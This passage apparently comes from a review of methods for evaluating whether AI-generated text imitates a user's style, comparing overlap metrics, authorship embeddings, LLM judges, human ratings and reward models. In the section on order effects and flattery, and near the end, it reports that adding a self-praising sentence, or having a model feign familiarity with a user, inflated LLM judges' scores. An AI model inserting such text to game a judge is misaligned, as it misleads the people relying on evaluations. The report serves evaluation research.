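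BLEU and gpt-4.1 did better on the same items, so the two candidates must have differed in ways these metrics could detect, though the differences may not have been in style. GPT-4o was given another text by the same author and could have reused favourite subjects or stock phrases from it, which would increase the word overlap with the reference.

Length may also have helped BLEU. In seven of the eight collections, the unpersonalized texts were longer on average than the personalized ones, and in six the personalized texts were closer in length to the reference. BLEU measures the share of the generated text that matches the reference, so extra words lower the score. METEOR depends mainly on how much of the reference is covered, so extra words lower it less. It had the lowest accuracy of the overlap metrics in the third version. The length of a person's emails or reviews is arguably part of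 their style, but a developer can match it without matching any other part of that style.

Jangra and colleagues suggest two reasons for the overlap metrics' accuracy. The first is that texts of a few hundred words give the metrics more to count than the single sentences used in earlier studies, which found them useless for style. The metrics did worse on collections with shorter reference texts, which supports this explanation. The second is that GPT-4o may have seen the real texts in training and partly reproduced them. This seems a less convincing explanation of BLEU's accuracy, because GPT-4o wrote both candidates from the same prompt. Memorised passages would favour the right candidate only if the author's sample helped the model recall them.

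LUAR might have done better than the two embeddings in the different-author version. On single posts from Sawant's blogs, its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.54 for a vocabulary comparison that gives rare words more weight. How LUAR would have done in the third version is harder to predict, because in Sawant's experiment, showing the generator a blogger's posts barely raised LUAR scores, even with five posts pooled.

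Whether an embedding or a judge is more accurate also depends on the kind of text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) tested whether the Wegmann model and a GPT-4o judge could tell the real continuation from a machine-written one, using 600 passages of 500 words. When GPT-4o wrote the false continuation, the embedding was right 82% of the time and the judge 68%. When Llama 70B wrote it, the embedding was right 81% of the time and the judge 85%, a difference that could be chance. The embedding was right about every podcast transcript, while the judge scored 33% and 50% in the two conditions, perhaps because it mistook polished prose for the real continuation. On fiction, the judge scored 96% and 100%, and the embedding 70% and 67%. However, the false continuations were always machine-written, so the embedding may have succeeded by recognising human writing in general.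 The test doesn't show which tool is better at comparing two machine-written imitations.

### Combining metrics

Since the metrics fail on different items, a majority vote among several could be more accurate than any one alone. In the different-author version, ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance disagreed on 35% of the items, although both had an average accuracy of 0.722 over all three versions. ROUGE-1 and BLEU, which both count words, disagreed on 22%. If three metrics were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time.

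Jangra and colleagues combined metrics by simple majority vote and by a vote that gave more weight to the more accurate metrics. A weighted vote of BLEU, ROUGE-2 and the two style embeddings had an average accuracy of 0.780, compared with 0.733 for BLEU, the best of the four. In the personalized-or-not version, the weighted vote scored 0.670, about the same as gpt-4.1, without using a language model as a judge.

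Adding gpt-4.1 to the vote helped much less. The best combination averaged 0.821, compared with 0.815 for gpt-4.1 alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in any version. Jangra and colleagues write in their abstract that ensembles "consistently" outperform single metrics, but their results support this only for ensembles of about equally weak metrics. Even those gains are probably too high, because they report the combinations that did best on the test items and took the weights from the same items. For this reason, they describe the weighted vote as an upper bound, not a method to deploy.

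The follow-up study, by Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, found a larger benefit. They had models rewrite texts in the style of a reference text in ten languages, and collected human ratings of the results. They then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from the output of each of 32 metrics, or from several metrics together, and tested it on items it hadn't seen. Its quality score is

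quality = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E_H)

where E is the average error of the predictions, E₀ is the error from always predicting the average rating, and E_H is the error of one human annotator in predicting the other two. A useless metric gets 0, and one that predicts the ratings as well as a human annotator gets 1.

On style, the best single metrics scored 0.43, and combining all the metrics raised the score to 0.78. On factual accuracy, where some single metrics were already strong, combining them added little. This agrees with the earlier finding that ensembles help when every member is weak. However, someone has to collect human ratings in each language before the ensemble can be used.

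The two best single metrics for style were a count of copied text and LaBSE, an embedding of meaning. Both did better than the strongest LLM judges, although neither was designed to measure style. They may not capture style, because a model trained on ratings can exploit anything that predicts them. For example, if rewrites of encyclopedia articles tend to get low ratings for style, a metric that reveals which texts are encyclopedia articles will look useful. LUAR was again not among the metrics.

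### Three measures of the same imitations

Sawant did include LUAR, and compared it with a judge and with function-word frequencies on his 1,000 generated blog posts. The judge was GLM-4 32B, while Qwen 3 32B had written the posts, because models may favour their own output. The judging had three steps:

1. The judge read ten posts by a blogger and turned five distinctive traits of style into yes-or-no questions, which it kept for all later posts.
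2. It answered those questions about a generated post. The share of yeses is the trait match rate.
3. In a separate call, it read the generated post beside a real one and decided whether the same person could have written both.

Sawant kept the last two steps apart because asking about authorship in the same call had changed the answers about traits.

| | Trait match rate | Judged same author | Function-word similarity |
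|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Few-shot | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Profile extraction | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrastive | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
| Real posts by the blogger | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
| Real posts by other bloggers | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

The best method depends on the metric. Profile extraction is clearly ahead on traits and narrowly ahead on function words, while the contrastive method is ahead on judged authorship. Few-shot prompting has the highest average LUAR score, but all the methods' LUAR scores are nearly the same.

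Profile extraction scored higher than the real blogger on trait match rate, 0.542 to 0.427. An imitation can't be more like the author than the author is, so the trait match rate must be measuring something other than likeness to the author. Sawant's explanation is that in both the method and the judge, a language model reads a blogger's posts and lists habits of style, so a post written to one list will do well when another model checks it against a similar list. Sawant concludes that the trait match rate measures how well a model follows instructions.

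This circularity probably works through exaggeration. Suppose a blogger opens one post in three with a question. The profile might list "opens with questions", and its prompt includes an instruction to follow every detail, so every generated post would open with one. The generated posts would then score higher on that trait than the blogger's own posts, despite matching the blogger's habit less closely.

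The traits are also unreliable. When Sawant had the judge extract them three times for each of ten bloggers, the lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.22. This is the number of traits two lists share, divided by the number of distinct traits across both. Two lists of five that share two traits have a similarity of 2 / 8 = 0.25, so a typical pair shared slightly fewer than two. The main experiment used the same list for all four methods for each blogger, so no method had an easier list, but a new list might have changed the results. The lists also hardly identified the bloggers, since real posts by other people matched 39.0% of a blogger's traits and the blogger's own posts matched 42.7%.

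Function-word similarity fails the same test. Every personalization method scored higher than the blogger's real posts, and even the unpersonalized posts scored almost the same. Sawant suggests that language models use function words in average proportions whatever the prompt. A real 200-word post will by chance use some words more often than the blogger usually does, so a machine-written post with average proportions can be closer to the blogger's overall frequencies.

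The judge's verdicts on authorship separate the human bloggers better, accepting 30% of posts by the same blogger and 7% of posts by other bloggers. But the judge also accepted 22% of the unpersonalized posts, three times the rate for other bloggers' posts, possibly because the generated posts were on the same subjects as the real posts beside them. The prompt had told the judge to ignore the subject. LUAR had the opposite bias and rated the unpersonalized posts far below those of other bloggers.

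The judge's results also depended on how Sawant wrote the generator's prompts. In a trial where the prompts contained the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary, the judge accepted 50% of the unpersonalized posts. Few-shot prompting scored 0.080 lower on traits than no personalization in this trial, but 0.049 higher when the prompts contained summaries.

### What the low correlations mean

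Across the 1,000 posts, LUAR had a correlation of 0.013 with the trait match rate and 0.026 with function words, and the correlation between traits and function words was 0.067. In the workshop paper, Sawant takes this as evidence that the three measure different constructs. The correlations alone don't establish this, for three reasons.

Noise lowers correlations. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error, then

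observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Each LUAR score here comes from a single generated post, and LUAR is much less accurate on single posts than on five. The trait match rate comes from only five yes-or-no answers. If their reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.2, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.14. Sawant's 95% interval for the correlation between LUAR and traits runs from −0.049 to 0.075, so with those reliabilities the true correlation could be at most 0.27. With reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, it could be as high as 0.53. With this much noise, the true correlation could be moderate, but it is unlikely to be near-perfect.

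The posts may also have been too similar in quality. On LUAR, the four methods hardly differ, and all are far from the real bloggers. If a thousand imitations are about equally poor, two valid measures of imitation will have little real variation to agree on. Adding genuine posts to the sample could test this. All the measures already rank a blogger's own posts above other people's.

The third problem is that the correlations pool 50 bloggers. Each blogger has different trait questions, and some are easier to satisfy than others. Almost any generated post will match the trait "writes in the first person", for example, though LUAR may give the same posts low scores. Computing the correlations separately for each blogger would remove such differences. Jangra and de Wynter had a similar problem with LaBSE. Its average correlation with human ratings of style was only 0.07, because the correlation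 was positive in most languages but strongly negative in Frisian and Japanese. After they calibrated LaBSE separately for each language, it was one of the two best single metrics.

The correlations show that these scores aren't interchangeable. A developer who used only the trait match rate would choose profile extraction, but the LUAR scores give no reason to. The comparison with real posts is better evidence about which score to trust. The blogger's own posts score well above every imitation on LUAR, as they should on a valid measure, but on every other measure at least one method scores higher than the blogger.

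### Order effects and flattery

LLM judges have weaknesses unrelated to style. In *ExPerT*, Salemi and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, which of two personalized texts was better, then swapped their order and asked again. Its preferred text changed in 88% of cases. Choosing at random would produce a change in only 50%, so Gemma was mostly choosing by position.

Newer judges do better, though the evidence comes from other tasks. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on general questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. But a judge with no overall preference for either position can still be inconsistent if it favours the first text in some pairs and the second in others. *Disentangling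 and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that when judges had to choose between two summaries, swapping them reversed 24% of the verdicts of GPT-OSS-120B and 53% of those of DeepSeek-V3.1. Two drafts by the same model in the same user's style may be even harder to tell apart, in which case order could decide more of the verdicts. Developers can ask in both orders and ignore inconsistent verdicts, but this doubles the number of judge calls. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem, because it scores each draft separately.

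Salemi and colleagues also found that they could raise the scores Gemma gave as a judge by adding a sentence to the generated texts saying that the text was the best possible answer. When Gemma rated texts one at a time, this raised scores by 12.9% on average.

ExPerT, their own method, tries to avoid such problems by splitting the judgment into small steps. A language model divides the generated text and the user's real text into aspects, which are the separate points each one makes, and lists the sentences that support them. It then looks for a counterpart to each aspect in the other text. For each match, it answers two separate questions: whether the content agrees and whether the writing style does. In the main version, a match earns half a point for each yes. Recall is the total divided by the number of aspects in the real text, precision is the total divided by the number in the generated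 text, and the final score is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the real review makes four points and the generated one makes five, three of which match. If one match agrees in both content and style, one only in content and one in neither, the matches total 1.5. Recall is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375, precision is 1.5 / 5 = 0.30, and the score is 0.33.

Adding the flattering sentence lowered ExPerT's scores, by up to 43% on one of the datasets. Salemi and colleagues count this as a strength, and it does remove the incentive to flatter. But such a large drop after one added sentence also suggests that the score is unstable.

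Another test replaced a growing share of the user profiles with other people's before generating the texts. The average score fell steadily, so ExPerT does respond to whose profile the model saw, but it may be responding mostly to content. It evaluates style and content separately, but evaluates style only where two aspects match. A generated review that imitated the user's voice perfectly would score zero if it made none of the same points as the user's own review. For the same reason, ExPerT can't compare a generated text with the user's writing on other subjects, as an authorship score can.

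Salemi and colleagues compared ExPerT with human choices on 100 pairs of generated texts. Three annotators per pair chose the text closer to the user's real one in content and style. ExPerT agreed with the majority on 74 pairs, G-Eval (an ordinary LLM judge) on 69, and BLEU on 47. The researchers had picked only pairs on which the metrics disagreed, so BLEU's agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. A version of ExPerT that counted only content agreed with the annotators on 71 pairs, and one that counted only style on 62, so the annotators seem to have paid more attention to content than to style.

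## Comparison with human judgments

Researchers often test an automatic metric by comparing it with human judgments. When the metric is meant to measure how well a text imitates someone's style, the result depends on who the judges are.

The author can say whether a text feels like her own and whether she would send it, but she may not know her writing habits well. Few people could say how often they use "but" or an em dash. A stranger who reads a few samples can compare obvious features, such as slang and sentence length, but doesn't know which of them matter to the author. A friend, colleague or scholar who has read a lot of the author's work can say whether a text would pass as hers. An authorship score is closest to the stranger's judgment, because it also relies on a few samples.

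### Authors judging their own texts

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) put the question to the writers themselves. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. They recruited 100 people online and analysed 81, excluding those who never edited a draft or didn't finish. Each participant chose six kinds of personal text from a list of eight that included wedding vows and an apology letter. Participants wrote two unaided. For each of the other four, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

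To choose an embedding, the researchers tested six on the unaided texts. For a given text, each embedding ranked 81 candidates, one of which was the same person's other text. LUAR ranked that text first 45% of the time, compared with 28% for the Wegmann model, 25% for StyleDistance and 1% for random guessing.

On tasks where participants considered personal style most important, editing raised the texts' LUAR similarity to the participants' unaided writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered their similarity to machine-written texts from 0.73 to 0.69. Over all tasks, average similarity to the participants' unaided writing rose by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.55). But the edited texts were still much closer to machine-written text than to the participants' own writing (g = 1.43).

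Baumler and colleagues also compared the edited texts with other participants' unaided writing, which several of the imitation experiments did not do. When an edit left a text's grammatical acceptability unchanged, its similarity to the participant's own writing rose by about 0.042 and to other people's by 0.015. So roughly a third of the gain came from sounding less like a machine in general, and the rest was specific to the participant.

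Participants rated, on a five-point scale, how well each text captured their style. They rated the edited texts well above the drafts (g = 0.56) and about the same as the texts they had written unaided (g = 0.01, 95% interval −0.17 to 0.19). This interval rules out all but a small difference between the edited and unaided texts, although the difference measured with LUAR was large.

The correlation between perceived and measured similarity was 0.244, so either one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Baumler and colleagues calculated it within participants, so differences in how high people's ratings are in general don't affect it. Noise is probably part of the reason the correlation is low. If the LUAR scores and the ratings had reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the true correlation would be 0.55.

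### Missed traces or irrelevant features

One explanation for the gap is that people overlook signs of machine writing in text they have edited. The edits partly support this. Participants removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes in their drafts. Words such as "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding" each appeared about 15 to 30 times in the drafts and at most once in the unaided texts, yet participants deleted each only twice.

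The other explanation is that LUAR counts features that don't matter to the author. One participant added two sentences to a draft, misspelling "another" and leaving out the space after two commas. The additions raised LUAR similarity from 0.57 to 0.80, but correcting the errors lowered it to 0.70, so the errors accounted for almost half of the gain. The missing spaces were a habit, since the participant had also left out the space after all six commas in their unaided writing. They help identify the participant, but the participant probably wouldn't want an assistant to reproduce them.

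Each explanation could be true of some features. Researchers could test this by pointing out the remaining traces to participants and asking them to rate the text again. If the ratings dropped, participants had missed something they cared about; otherwise, the traces didn't matter to them.

The ratings may also be too generous. Baumler and colleagues told participants that a $3 bonus depended on keeping a consistent style throughout the study (everyone eventually received it). This gave participants a reason to say that the edited texts sounded like them.

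The LUAR scores may underestimate how well the edited texts matched each person's writing, because the researchers had only two reference texts per person, both written for different tasks from the edited texts. Even with genuine texts, LUAR ranked the author's other text first less than half the time. The two embeddings also contradicted each other on small groups. According to the Wegmann model, the unedited drafts were closer to the writing of 10 white participants than to that of 23 Hispanic or non-white participants who wanted their ethnicity to come across, while LUAR showed the opposite.

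The participants invented the details in their texts and knew nobody would receive them, so they may have been less particular than they would be about a real apology. Still, their perceptions seem to matter for whether people would use such a tool. Perceived similarity correlated at 0.774 with their stated willingness to use the text, and 58 of the 81 participants said they would rather edit a draft than write alone in future.

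### How well readers recognise a writer

People who know someone's writing can recognise new examples of it, though not reliably. *The Recognizability of Individual Creative Styles Within and Across Domains* (Gabora, O'Connor and Ranjan, 2012) tested 29 creative writing students in groups of six to eight. The students correctly identified which classmate had written an unfamiliar passage 41% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. With passages by ten famous writers, including Jane Austen and Ernest Hemingway, they were right 37% of the time, compared with 10% from guessing. The passages contained no revealing names, but the writers' favourite subjects may still have helped the students identify them.

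Subject matter and distinctive words seem to be important clues for human readers, as they are for many embeddings. *Comparing Human and Model Perception of Writing Style under Controlled Perturbations* (Księżniak, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Rexha and colleagues in which people matched texts to authors better than chance. Their accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed obvious verbal markers or hints about the topic.

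Imitations of a particular writer are harder for people to detect. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Participants saw Dennett's answer to a question alongside four by the model and tried to pick his. Experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, while ordinary participants did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The test used ten questions and 25 experts, according to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023). The experts may have relied on what they knew of Dennett's views as much as on his writing style.

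Most people are also bad at noticing that a text is machine-written, which makes it more plausible that Baumler and colleagues' participants missed the traces. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions, such as those in online profiles, and identified the AI-generated ones with 50–52% accuracy, about the same as guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. But people who use language models for writing every day identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

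The best current models can sometimes take the place of a reader who knows the author. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by very active Reddit users, without other samples or a list of candidates, and it named the right user 69% of the time. This depends on the author's writing being in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by those it rated as unknown. Such a model could perhaps judge imitations of a well-known blogger, but it would have no special knowledge of someone whose writing is mostly private emails. These tests also used genuine texts, and a model might recognise the target of a poor imitation from the subject alone.

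### Expert and general readers of literary imitations

The difference between readers is clearest in a study of literary style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what to write. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works.

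The same 28 writers, along with 516 college-educated general readers, then compared pairs of imitations, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups also saw a real excerpt by the imitated author. The table gives the percentage of choices that favoured the model. The figures for prompted models are converted from the published odds ratios.

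| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Closer in style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer in style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, general readers | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios make these preferences look more extreme because the study divides the odds of choosing the model's text by the odds of choosing the human's. Trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model 74% of the time, or by a little under three to one, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16.

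General readers' judgments suggested that prompted models imitate famous authors as well as trained writers do. Trained writers clearly disagreed, and their judgments of style were more consistent with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.10 for general readers. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Machine traces explain part of the difference. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained writers, the odds of choosing a prompted text for its style fell by a factor of 6.3 from the bottom to the top of Pangram's scale. Among general readers, the odds barely changed. Trained writers thus seem to penalise machine traces, as LUAR does.

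The fine-tuning results don't show that the model's passages could pass as the authors' own, because readers compared them with human imitations rather than with new work by the authors. The two columns also cover different sets of authors, and only GPT-4o was fine-tuned. How much an author had written made little difference to the results, but all of these authors had published books, so someone with a few hundred emails may not benefit as much from fine-tuning.

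### Strangers comparing everyday texts

Readers have much more trouble with the small differences in ordinary personalized text. Jangra and colleagues gave three annotators 396 items from six of their collections, including reviews, blogs and news. Each item had a sample of the author's writing, a request and two responses by GPT-4o, one personalized and one not. The annotators said which response covered the requested content better, which matched the author's style better and which they would use in writing their own answer.

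The judges' agreement was fairly stable. It was 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on usefulness, and when the same people judged 129 of the items again a month later, it was 0.736, 0.615 and 0.385. Jangra and colleagues conclude that style is more subjective than content, and that preferences about what to use vary between people and within one person.

The paper's chance agreement of 0.2 is too low a baseline for the 0.641, because it assumes that annotators use all five possible answers equally often. The most common answer was "Both", and the three annotators chose one response over the other in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 items. If those counts refer to the style question and all the remaining answers were "Both", annotators answering at random in those proportions would agree about 73% of the time. The true chance figure is lower, because some of the other answers were "None"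 or "can't tell", but much of the agreement on style probably comes from annotators not seeing a difference.

This makes the labels a poor standard for choosing a metric. Jangra and colleagues compared the metrics with the annotators' clear choices using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. ROUGE-L scored highest, at only 0.10. The judge gpt-4.1 scored 0.08, StyleDistance 0.05 and the Wegmann model 0.005. With so few clear choices, these differences are weak evidence that one metric is better than another. The low scores could mean that the metrics are bad, that the annotators couldn't judge the texts, or that GPT-4o had barely imitated the authors.

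### What low agreement can prove

Readers' mistakes limit how well any metric can agree with them. Suppose one of two texts is closer to the author's style, and each reader independently picks it 70% of the time. Two readers will agree on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs. A perfect metric will agree with a single reader on 70% of pairs and with the majority of three readers on 78%, and all of its disagreements will be due to readers' errors.

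With enough judgments, researchers can identify a bad metric despite this noise. A metric that picked at random would agree with single readers 50% of the time. With 1,000 independent judgments, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so researchers could easily tell the random metric from the perfect one. With 40 judgments, about as many clear choices as two of Jangra and colleagues' annotators made, the margin is about 15 points, which is too wide to rank metrics of similar quality.

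Measured agreement between readers also depends on the statistic used. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), students read an original post and two machine rewrites of it, one by a new system called SEAMS and one by an older method, and chose the rewrite that sounded more like the post's author. Agreement over the 180 items was 0.103 on Krippendorff's alpha but 0.303 on Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance but corrects less when one answer is much more common than the others. Readers had preferred SEAMS at a similar rate on nearly every item.

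The two statistics can differ widely. For example, if two readers each prefer the same system 90% of the time, but their exceptions are random, they agree on 82% of items. Alpha is about 0, because people who picked that system 90% of the time without reading anything would agree just as often, while AC1 is 0.78. The readers agree about which system is better overall, but not about which items are the exceptions. Their judgments could therefore show that a metric ranks the two systems wrongly, but couldn't be used to check its results on individual texts.

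Agreement in the SEAMS study was somewhat higher when the Wegmann model placed the two rewrites further apart. The rank correlation was 0.17, which is weak evidence that the embedding picks up differences that readers can see. It also suggests that readers disagree partly because the texts are too similar, in which case better instructions would not help much.

In other cases, the question may be too vague. For *StyleDistance* (2024), which introduced the embedding of that name, ten graduate students used a definition to judge whether a sentence had a particular feature of style. Alpha was 0.55, and on average about eight of the ten gave the same answer. People who agree about individual features can still disagree about overall style if one gives more weight to punctuation and another to tone. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement, and a metric could match one reader's judgments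 well but not the other's.

Human judges can agree closely and still give invalid labels. They may all choose the more polished text, or the one on a familiar subject, and a metric that gives a different result could be right. Using three judges per item, as in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), reduces random error but not a bias that all three share.

Disagreement with people is strong evidence against a metric only if those people can recognise the author's genuine writing. *HyperStyler* (2026), a study of style transfer, includes a short test of this skill. Annotators see five texts by each of two authors and decide which author wrote another text. The test has only three items, so one person in eight would get them all right by guessing, but a longer version could identify competent judges. Researchers could give the same test to an author's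 friends and colleagues, then ask them to judge the imitations. These readers are the most likely to receive an apology or email from the author, and Baumler and colleagues point out that they might notice traces the author had missed.

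## Comparison with reward models and with what users want

Judgments of style don't show whether users prefer the texts that an authorship score ranks highly. Developers train reward models to predict such preferences, so a reward model seems like the obvious standard to compare an authorship score against, provided that it predicts them well.

### Learning from choices

The usual training data are choices. A user u sees two responses to a prompt x and picks one, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 method for paired comparisons, turns the difference into a probability:

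P(u prefers y⁺ to y⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u))))

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Equal rewards imply a 50% chance that the user prefers y⁺, and a reward for y⁺ that is higher by 2 implies an 88% chance. As in LUAR's training, only differences matter, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself.

A general reward model leaves out the user, u, and predicts what people choose on average. Developers can personalize it by adding a written description of the user to the input, by treating each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, or by training a separate model for each user. Training separate models requires a lot of data from each user, and few people have made hundreds of recorded choices.

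A verification model's training data show who wrote each text, but not whether anyone liked it. The model needs only writing samples, which most people have already produced. But a reward model can score an answer that the user could never have written, such as an explanation of a tax rule. As Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) point out in *APM*, users read an assistant's responses and don't write them, so there is no user-written response to compare with. An authorship score can only compare the assistant's answer with the user's own messages.

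### A reward model trained on authorship

Some researchers use a person's writing as evidence of what that person prefers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *PersRM-R1* because they had no recorded choices to use. They wanted a reward model that could learn a person's preferences from one or a few writing samples.

Each training example contains a prompt, a sample of an author's writing, and a preferred and a rejected response. The preferred response is either another text by the same author or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The rejected response is a text by someone else, a loosely related or off-topic text by a language model, or a language model's imitation of the author.

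A large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, compared both responses with the sample, explained its reasoning and scored them. Li and colleagues discarded explanations that favoured the rejected response and fine-tuned smaller Qwen models on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the model scored the preferred response higher, 0 if it did not, and −1 if its answer was badly formatted.

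They tested the result on news articles from the CCAT collection and on emails, essays and other texts from the CMCC collection. They also tested it on blogs, interviews and chat logs, genres absent from the training data. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

| | CCAT | CMCC | New genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general reward models | 65–68 | 68–69 | 63–69 |
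| Qwen 2.5 7B before training | 77.6 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| PersRM-R1 7B | 93.8 | 94.6 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.7 |

Training clearly helped the small model, although a model ten times its size did as well without that training. None of the test authors appeared in the training data. But there were only three authors in the CCAT test, two in the CMCC test and three in the new genres, so accuracy could be quite different for other writers.

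The larger problem is that PersRM-R1's preference pairs don't record anyone's choices. The model predicts which text is more likely to be the author's, so it is a verifier that outputs rewards. If its scores agreed with LUAR's, this would show only that two authorship methods agree, which tells us nothing about what users prefer. People wrote the preferred responses, apart from the substituted synonyms, but language models wrote two of the three kinds of rejected response. On pairs with those two kinds, a model can pick the preferred response by recognising machine-written text. PersRM-R1's accuracy on pairs of texts by two human authors would therefore be more informative than its overall accuracy.

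Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, train a personalized generator with the Bradley–Terry formula, labelling the user's real text as preferred and a language model's generic text as rejected in every pair. The generator may therefore learn to sound more like a person in general, as well as more like this user. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) describes authorship attribution as a task that can be reformulated as personalized alignment. Both studies assume that people prefer text like their own, and a comparison of authorship scores with preferences should test that assumption.

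### Preferences about content

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on preferences that are mainly about content. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, the benchmark that lists the aspects each asker wants covered. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the asker's list (the preferred answer) and one that deliberately avoided it (the rejected answer). In one example, the asker has a problem at work and the list includes communication with a supervisor. The preferred answer encourages a conversation with the supervisor, and the rejected answer gives technical advice. A reward model is right if it scores the preferred answer higher.

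The best model was Gemini 3 Flash itself, with accuracies of 72.36%, 75.94% and 75.51% in the three subject areas. In the main test, the reward models saw only the question and the answers, so these figures don't show how well the models use information about a user. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between what one person wants and what most people want. They describe the paired answers as equally good apart from personal fit, but their human raters scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale. This difference may also help explain the results, because a model could pick many of the right answers just by picking the more helpful one.

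Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose to 98–99% when it received the asker's list, so the pairs are clear enough. The hard part is inferring the list from the user's earlier writing. Adding up to ten of the user's earlier posts to the input made standard reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned five types of personalized reward model, and none exceeded 71% accuracy with the user's history.

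Even the ranking of reward models on this benchmark is a poor guide to their usefulness. Ma and colleagues used six of them to choose the best of 16 answers from a small language model, then checked the chosen answers against the users' lists. The rank correlation between accuracy on the benchmark and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.26. The least accurate model, at 49–59%, was the second best at choosing answers. Ma and colleagues call benchmark accuracy a faithful predictor of performance in practice, mainly because it did better than two earlier benchmarks and identified the best model, but results from six models are weak support for that claim.

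### Reward models and human ratings

Ma and colleagues defined preference by a list, whereas Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected human ratings in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They extracted facts about users, such as their job or taste in films, from real chatbot conversations, and had five language models write a generic and a personalized response to each prompt in a set. Three paid annotators then rated which response they preferred given each relevant fact. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 is neutral, and 54.6% of the personalized responses were no better than the generic ones.

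Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models to predict such ratings, but the models' predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with them. The annotators' own ratings had a correlation of just 0.325 with one another. If their disagreements are random noise, the formula used earlier for noisy measures implies that a perfect model of their shared judgment would have a correlation of roughly 0.77 with the three annotators' average rating, and a fourth annotator would have one of roughly 0.44. So the reward models did somewhat worse than another annotator would, and much worse than the best possible model. This may be partly because the study collected only 1,101 ratings of this kind.

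These ratings also come from annotators who weren't the users in the conversations and could only guess what someone with a certain job or hobby would like. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that the user should ideally be the judge. A reward model that predicted the annotators' ratings perfectly could still fail to predict what the user prefers.

LLM judges weren't a better standard. Llama 3.3 70B correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.38, but it rated the personalized responses far too generously, at 4.0 on average. Several judges gave extra credit to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning", while the human annotators hardly cared. In a more extreme case, Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no user information, and a judge's average personalization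 rating rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

Reward models are therefore an imperfect standard for judging authorship scores. A disagreement between the two may be the reward model's error, and agreement is weaker evidence if the reward model learned from authorship, as PersRM-R1 did.

### Mimicry against usefulness

The main objection to using authorship scores for personalized alignment is that a verifier can give surface mimicry a high score when the user cares about something else. This objection holds regardless of the quality of any reward model.

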